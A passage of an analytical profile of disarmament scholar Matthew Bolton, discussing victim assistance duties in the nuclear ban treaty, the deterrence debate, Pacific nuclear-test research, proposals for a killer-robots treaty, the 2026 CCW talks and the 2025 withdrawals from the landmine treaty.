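It is hard to say how much of the success belongs to the team. According to a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, "sections of civil society, including ICAN" campaigned strongly for these duties before and during the talks. Negotiators already expected them, the post adds, because the treaty grew out of a humanitarian initiative and campaigners could argue that it should not fall behind the landmine and cluster munitions bans. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reports in *Understanding Victim Assistance and Environmental Remediation* that it worked closely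 with ICAN during the negotiations. These accounts credit a coalition rather than Bolton in particular. His working paper is good evidence that he took part and that his side's requests were specific. But several groups were asking for much the same things, and any of them, or a sympathetic delegate drawing on the cluster munitions treaty, could have supplied the wording.

States adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. That autumn the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to ICAN, a coalition of several hundred organisations, partly for its "ground-breaking efforts to achieve a treaty-based prohibition on such weapons". The prize went to the coalition rather than to Bolton or any other individual. In *A Nobel Peace Prize and the Pope*, Pace University wrote of its professors and students that "their efforts have paid off", which is fair if readers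 keep in mind that many other people worked towards the same goal.

### Who pays for the damage

Article 6 places its duties on the state where the victims live or the contaminated land lies. This looks perverse when another power used that state as a test site. The law article *You Were Bombed and Now You Have to Pay for It* makes this complaint in its title and points out that affected states have the primary responsibility for fulfilling the obligations. Landmine treaties follow the same rule because the government of the territory controls the hospitals and the land, and victims should not have to wait for a foreign power to accept blame.

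*Humanitarian Action to Address Nuclear Harm* (2017), from FES, the German foundation that later published Bolton on autonomous weapons, answers that the treaty's duties of cooperation keep the burden from falling "unduly" on affected states. This is only partly convincing. Article 7 makes a party that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for assisting the states it harmed, but every country known to have tested one has stayed out of the treaty, so for now nobody has that duty. The money has to come from states that had no part in the tests, and each can judge for itself whether it is "in a position" to pay. Article 6 at least leaves other legal claims open, so an affected state that accepts the treaty's duties does not give up its case against the country that did the damage.

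Campaigners have since had to turn general duties into programmes. *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026), a report by the British security think tank BASIC, makes recommendations on who is responsible, who has authority to decide and what would count as success. These basic matters were still open five years after the treaty took effect. At the conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, governments agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

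### The nuclear-armed states

The treaty now has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed without ratifying it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they are a majority of the world's countries, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that all nine stayed away from the review conference, as did the NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection.

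The United States, Britain and France said in a joint statement on the day the treaty was adopted that they would never join it. They argued that the ban ignored the realities of international security, and that nuclear deterrence, in which the threat of a nuclear reply discourages attack, had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. They added that the ban would not eliminate a single weapon and would divide states that needed to stand together against proliferation, above all by North Korea.

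The treaty's supporters dispute the premise. The review conference's declaration refers to "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and calls the weapons a threat to the security of every state (Jiji Press, 2026, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*). The conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, said it "defies credibility" that states could keep nuclear weapons forever and never use them, even by accident. The reasoning is that even a small chance of a nuclear detonation each year makes one likely over enough years, however well deterrence works in any one of them. Melissa Parke, ICAN's executive director, said that nobody can responsibly manage "a genocidal capability".

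Neither side can prove its case about deterrence, because the absence of nuclear war since 1945 could be due to deterrence or to luck. A defender of deterrence can accept Mabhongo's point about accidents and still fear that disarming would make a large conventional war more likely, particularly if one side disarmed first. Article 4 of the treaty allows a nuclear-armed state to join before it disarms, provided that it takes its weapons off operational status at once and destroys them under a binding, verified timetable, but the article does not require that state's rivals to do the same.

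The other objections are easier to check. The prediction that the ban would not remove any warheads has held up so far. More than 12,000 remain, and the president of the UN General Assembly told the conference that he expected the number to grow. The charge that the ban divides states looks weaker. Three consecutive review conferences of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the nuclear powers prefer, have failed to agree on an outcome, the first in 2015, two years before the ban existed. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons also expired without a successor in February 2026, for reasons that had little to do with ICAN.

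As part of his case against deterrence, Bolton argues in *Imagining Disarmament, Enchanting International Relations* (2020) that disarmament takes imagination as well as law and technical detail. He thinks weapons also draw power from myth and ritual. Scholars of international relations often leave this out, describing a disenchanted world in which states add up threats and weapons and those who hope for anything else are naive. Bolton thinks art, stories and religious traditions can help people picture security without weapons. As he told Gentile, "With nuclear weapons, we can stop treating them as normal."

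This explains why he takes stigma so seriously, and why so much of his campaigning involves survivors' testimony and students. It does not refute the deterrence argument. Strategists already agree that deterrence is psychological, since a threat works only if an opponent believes it. They worry that one society might stop believing in nuclear weapons while its rival still does, so an argument about imagination has to succeed in both.

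### Research on nuclear testing

After the treaty's adoption, Bolton turned his research to the people it was supposed to help. His Pace University profile lists field research in the Marshall Islands, Kiribati, French Polynesia, Fiji and the Cook Islands. In 2021 he and Minor published an introductory review of the continuing effects of nuclear weapons. That same year, Becky Alexis-Martin, Bolton and three others published a case study of Kiribati, a Pacific republic and former British colony.

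Britain and the United States exploded 33 nuclear devices at or near Kiritimati and Malden islands between 1957 and 1962, with a combined yield of about 31 megatons, according to the case study. About 40,000 British, Fijian, New Zealand and American personnel took part, and about 500 I-Kiribati civilians lived on Kiritimati at the time. Alexis-Martin, Bolton and their colleagues reviewed the known harm to people and the environment and how governments had responded. They concluded that existing measures had not met the survivors' needs or rights and that the ban treaty could bring in new aid. Kiribati is a clear example of the problem with Article 6 because it has joined the treaty while Britain and the United States have not. *You Were Bombed and Now You Have to Pay for It*, which criticizes the treaty's approach, cites the case study.

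In his 2022 article *Human Rights Fallout of Nuclear Detonations*, Bolton criticised "threshold thinking", the practice of recognising people as victims only when their radiation dose passes a set level. Under a rule France adopted in 2018, for example, officials could refuse compensation to people in French Polynesia whose dose they estimated at below one millisievert a year. Few islanders carried instruments to measure their exposure during the tests, so such decisions rest on later estimates, often by the government that conducted the tests. Bolton drew on the experience of test-affected communities in the Pacific and on human rights standards, and concluded that assistance should depend on people's rights and needs, with radiation dose as only one consideration.

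Bolton's argument is strongest for harms that radiation doses don't measure, such as a family's loss of its island. In November 2023 he and Welty travelled to the Marshall Islands with the World Council of Churches. The United States had carried out 67 atmospheric tests there in the 1940s and 1950s, with a combined force equal to more than 5,400 Nagasaki bombs, according to Gentile. Students, artists, officials and health workers described displacement and cultural trauma as well as illness and contamination. Welty noted that the country has no oncology unit, although radiation raises the risk of cancer.

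Cancer is a harder case because it is common everywhere, and administrators of a compensation scheme with no test of exposure cannot tell which cancers the bombs caused. They may then spread limited money thinly or pay people who were never near the fallout. This matters less for assistance than for compensation, because a clinic can treat patients without deciding who is responsible for their illness. The wording of Article 6 tends to support Bolton's position, since it covers people "affected by the use or testing of nuclear weapons" and sets no minimum dose, but governments still have to decide what "affected" means.

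In a 2024 chapter, Bolton and Welty asked whether the treaty provisions Bolton had lobbied for offer survivors justice or charity. Charity is help that the giver can choose to provide or stop, while justice would require those who caused the harm to admit it and put it right. The treaty has some of each. It goes beyond charity by making assistance a legal duty and tying it to human rights. But it cannot bind the governments that ran the tests, and without a trust fund survivors still depend on what other states decide to give.

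### New York City

Bolton also researched the nuclear history of New York City, where he teaches. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had its first headquarters there, and the army later kept as many as 200 nuclear warheads at sites in and around the city. The warheads are gone, but some places that handled radioactive material still need cleaning. In a 2023 article on these sites, Bolton and his former student Katherine Ketterer treat clean-up as "social archaeology", which uncovers neglected history along with contaminated soil. He wrote about this history again for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 2024.

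Bolton, Welty and several Pace students had belonged since 2018 to the New York Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a local group that lobbied the City Council. In 2021 the Council passed legislation that reaffirmed the city's status as a nuclear-weapons-free zone and created an advisory committee on the issue. It also called for the city's pension funds to sell their holdings in companies that make or maintain nuclear weapons, and for the United States to join the ban treaty. Gentile credits the campaign with persuading the Council. The measures have limited practical effect because a city cannot sign a treaty and can only ask the federal government to do so, but local officials can influence how pension money is invested.

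In September 2023 the Council's speaker, Adrienne Adams, appointed Bolton to the committee. Bolton, who had lobbied governments for two decades, described himself to Gentile as "an academic who has not worked in government before".

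## Present role and recent work, 2025–2026

Bolton has been interim chair of his department since 2025, and he remains a professor of political science and co-director of the institute. He is also affiliated with Pace's environmental science department, according to his Pace University profile. In 2025 he earned a master's degree in environmental studies from the State University of New York's College of Environmental Science and Forestry. His newer research is about politics in "a more-than-human world", on subjects ranging from the role of islands in international relations to conflict between bears and people in the Adirondack mountains. His earlier work on Pacific test sites and contaminated land in New York was also about damaged environments.

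His two most recent books came out in 2020, and neither his Pace profile nor his ICRAC biography mentions another in progress. His shorter work since then includes a 2025 chapter, written with D. Howlett, on the spread of community-led methods within an American aid organisation. In 2024 he and three colleagues had a grant from the Teagle Foundation to plan a public-service fellowship for Pace undergraduates.

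### Repairing the harm from autonomous weapons

In 2025 the institute published *Considering Victim Assistance and Remediation Provisions for a Treaty on Killer Robots*, which Bolton wrote with M. Hayes and L. Kube. Remediation means cleaning up polluted or dangerous land and water. The Stop Killer Robots campaign supported the report with a $4,000 grant. Bolton made the report's argument at the UN General Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons, in New York on 13 May 2025. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that officials from 96 countries attended the two days of consultations.

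Bolton (2025), in *Statement on Security in Open informal consultations at UN GA*, told the delegates that weapons treaties had included duties to repair harm for almost three decades, and that diplomats and campaigners had neglected these duties in the talks on killer robots. The history of the treaties mostly supports his first claim. *The origins and influence of victim assistance* traces the idea to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and credits the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions with making it a robust legal obligation. The 2006 Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities supplied a human rights framework. The 2017 nuclear ban also includes such duties, but the Arms Trade Treaty mentions victims' need for care only in its preamble.

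Autonomous weapons may fit the precedent less well, because most would not stay dangerous for decades as mines do. That weakens the case for remediation more than the case for victim assistance, since a person who loses a leg needs lifelong care regardless of which weapon caused the injury.

Bolton did not want negotiators to "copy and paste" the older clauses. He said new provisions should fill gaps in the law and strengthen existing duties rather than undermine them. He pointed to the disability convention and the UN's fund for torture victims as other models to consider. His statement gives no example of a provision that would undermine existing duties, but a killer robots treaty might do so if it promised help only to people injured by autonomous weapons. Members of the disability convention already have duties to disabled people, whatever caused the disability. Under the narrower promise,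 a health ministry might demand proof that software, not a human pilot, had chosen the target, and few patients could supply it. Bolton had criticised a similar test, based on radiation dose, in nuclear compensation. The cluster munitions treaty avoids the problem by forbidding discrimination between cluster munition victims and people disabled in other ways, so that clause might be worth copying.

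He put two examples to the panel as questions. In one, he asked who would be responsible for the pollution if an autonomous weapon sank a ship. If negotiators followed Article 6 of the nuclear ban treaty, responsibility would fall on the state with jurisdiction over the polluted area. If the oil drifted into a coastal state's waters, that state would be responsible even if it had no part in the war. On the high seas, where no state has jurisdiction over the water, responsibility might fall on nobody.

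The alternative is to make the state that launched the weapon pay for the damage. A state already owes reparation for damage its forces do by breaking the laws of war, even if it left the decision to a machine. But sinking an enemy warship is usually lawful, so the attacker may owe nothing, however much oil spills. A new clause would therefore add most if it imposed a duty for any use of the weapon, lawful or not. Countries with large navies would probably resist that more than anything else in the proposal.

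The other example is an armed autonomous drone that injures or disables civilians. Bolton asked how they would get medical care and rehabilitation, how anyone would prosecute those responsible, and how the victims would know that justice had been done. Care is mostly a question of money and could follow the landmine model, with other states helping to pay. Prosecution is harder, and the landmine clauses were never meant to provide that kind of justice. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* asked in 2015 whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander would end up in court if a robot broke the law. Each could blame the others, and criminal courts usually want proof that a particular person meant to do wrong or knowingly took the risk. According to Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a later report by the organisation and Harvard's human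 rights clinic found that autonomous weapons would contravene the right to a remedy.

Bolton himself raised the obvious objection that armies had not yet widely deployed autonomous weapons, so there were few victims to assist, and a good treaty might keep it that way. He answered that some governments would stay outside any treaty and that armed groups might ignore it. Events have since strengthened his answer. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) names Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa. But Deen is writing mainly about drones, many of which still have a human pilot, so it remains unclear how many people autonomous weapons have hurt. If a landmine counts as a simple killer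 robot, as Bolton has argued since 2012, such weapons have already hurt a great many people.

There is also a tactical problem that his answer does not address. Survivors helped persuade governments to ban landmines, but there is no comparable movement of killer robot survivors so far. Clauses about money and clean-up would also give reluctant governments more to object to. However, governments may accept such a duty more readily now than when they know what it will cost.

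Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* records that several states and civil society groups at the consultations made concrete suggestions for a treaty, including victim assistance and environmental remediation. The idea therefore had supporters, but they may not have got it from Bolton, since campaigners had pressed for the same duties in earlier treaties. Stop Killer Robots, his funder, gave it less prominence. It summed up its members' demands as a treaty of prohibitions and regulations, and listed legal accountability gaps among the dangers they had raised.

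### The autonomous weapons talks in late 2026

Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* notes that the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC jointly called for a treaty by 2026. Governments will miss that date. On 5 September 2026 the CCW's group of governmental experts finished three years of work in Geneva, and nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

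The text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But Human Rights Watch reported that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on weakening it. The final version covers only international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), whereas an earlier draft covered all international law. It leaves out ethical considerations and the design and development of weapons, and drops references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

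Some of these cuts make Bolton's questions harder to answer. Victims' right to a remedy comes largely from human rights law, and rules for armed conflict would not cover most use by police, which he had mentioned in New York. Traceability means being able to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack a target. Without it, investigators would struggle to establish who was to blame for injuring a civilian. Human Rights Watch's account of the text mentions no duties to victims, so his proposal seems to have made little progress in Geneva.

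Support for a treaty still grew. By September, 76 states wanted negotiations, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the membership. In the First Committee's autumn session, 163 states backed a resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. This was about as many as the year before. The CCW's members met in Geneva in November for a review conference, a periodic meeting that can change the convention's direction. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

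It was not enough under the consensus rule. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority gave up its text in search of agreement. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. To win over Russia and the United States, the majority agreed to replace "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still asked states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 they had been removed.

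States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle what it would contain or whether it would be binding. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the result as a softened agreement to extend discussions for two more years. Løvold clearly wants a treaty, and the ICRC (2026), though more cautious, also regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

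Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now look outside the CCW, as the governments behind the landmine and cluster munitions bans did. One possibility is the General Assembly, which Bolton had spoken up for in May 2025. He told delegates that the CCW's experts had not discussed victim assistance or remediation, and that raising them in New York showed "the potential value of this forum". A treaty from outside the CCW could include such duties more easily because Russia and the United States could not veto them. But it would bind neither country unless that country joined, so it would do little about a ship sunk or a civilian disabled by their forces.

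### The withdrawals from the landmine treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty, Bolton's usual model for new law, lost members in the same period. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland deposited their withdrawals, each with six months' notice, between 27 June and 20 August 2025, according to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. All five have now left. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, announced that he intended to withdraw his country too, according to The Week (2025), but under the treaty a withdrawal cannot take effect while the withdrawing country is at war.

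The five governments argued that their security had fundamentally changed. According to Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty*, they reasoned that giving up mines puts a country at a disadvantage against a likely enemy that has more troops and equipment and is free to use mines. Sydorenko and Ivasiv (2025), in *Security vs. Norms*, point to Russia's refusal to join the treaty and its widespread use of mines in Ukraine. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, spoke of "a race for security", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025).

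Before the countries left the Mine Ban Treaty, Bolton tried to answer them on military grounds in *Withdrawing from Mine Ban Treaty Would Be a Self-Inflicted Strategic Defeat*, a 2025 article for the magazine Inkstick. He called the idea that huge minefields deter invasion an outmoded Soviet doctrine. Soviet mines in Afghanistan maimed thousands of civilians but did not stop the mujahideen, and Iraqi minefields barely delayed the American invasion of 2003. He wrote that Russia has shown in Chechnya and Ukraine that it will accept enormous casualties, and that mines do nothing against aircraft or ships. The minefields would also harm the people living near them, perhaps for generations, since mines from the Second World War still kill civilians in North Africa.

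His examples are selective. The mujahideen were guerrillas, and Iraq faced an air force that could destroy the forces defending its minefields. But Russian minefields badly slowed Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, which is closer to the war that the Baltic states fear. Bolton concedes that mines might briefly delay a ground invasion, but a small country waiting for its allies may want little more than that.

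However, the treaty already left the five governments free to lay anti-vehicle mines, so they needed to show what anti-personnel mines would add. Defenders traditionally use anti-personnel mines to stop enemy engineers from clearing the anti-vehicle ones. Bolton's alternative is a device that a soldier detonates on command. The treaty permits such devices because it bans only mines that the victim sets off, and he thinks they are easier to direct at the intended target. This is his most useful point, because the devices would keep some of the military benefit while returning the decision to detonate to a person. But they also require a soldier to keep watch, and countries with long borders and small armies may want mines because they are short of soldiers.

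Bolton also accused the five of inconsistency, because four months before he wrote, all of them had joined an EU statement calling any use of anti-personnel mines, by anyone, "completely unacceptable". The reversal is awkward for him too, because the stigma he relies on did not keep the five governments committed to the treaty once they feared an invasion.

In a later interview with FairPlanet, summarised by Pace University, Bolton linked the retreat from the treaty to the war in Ukraine and resurgent militarism among NATO states. The remaining members expressed "regret" at their next meeting in Geneva and called the withdrawals a setback to their efforts to include every country, although some delegations acknowledged the security concerns of the five leaving.
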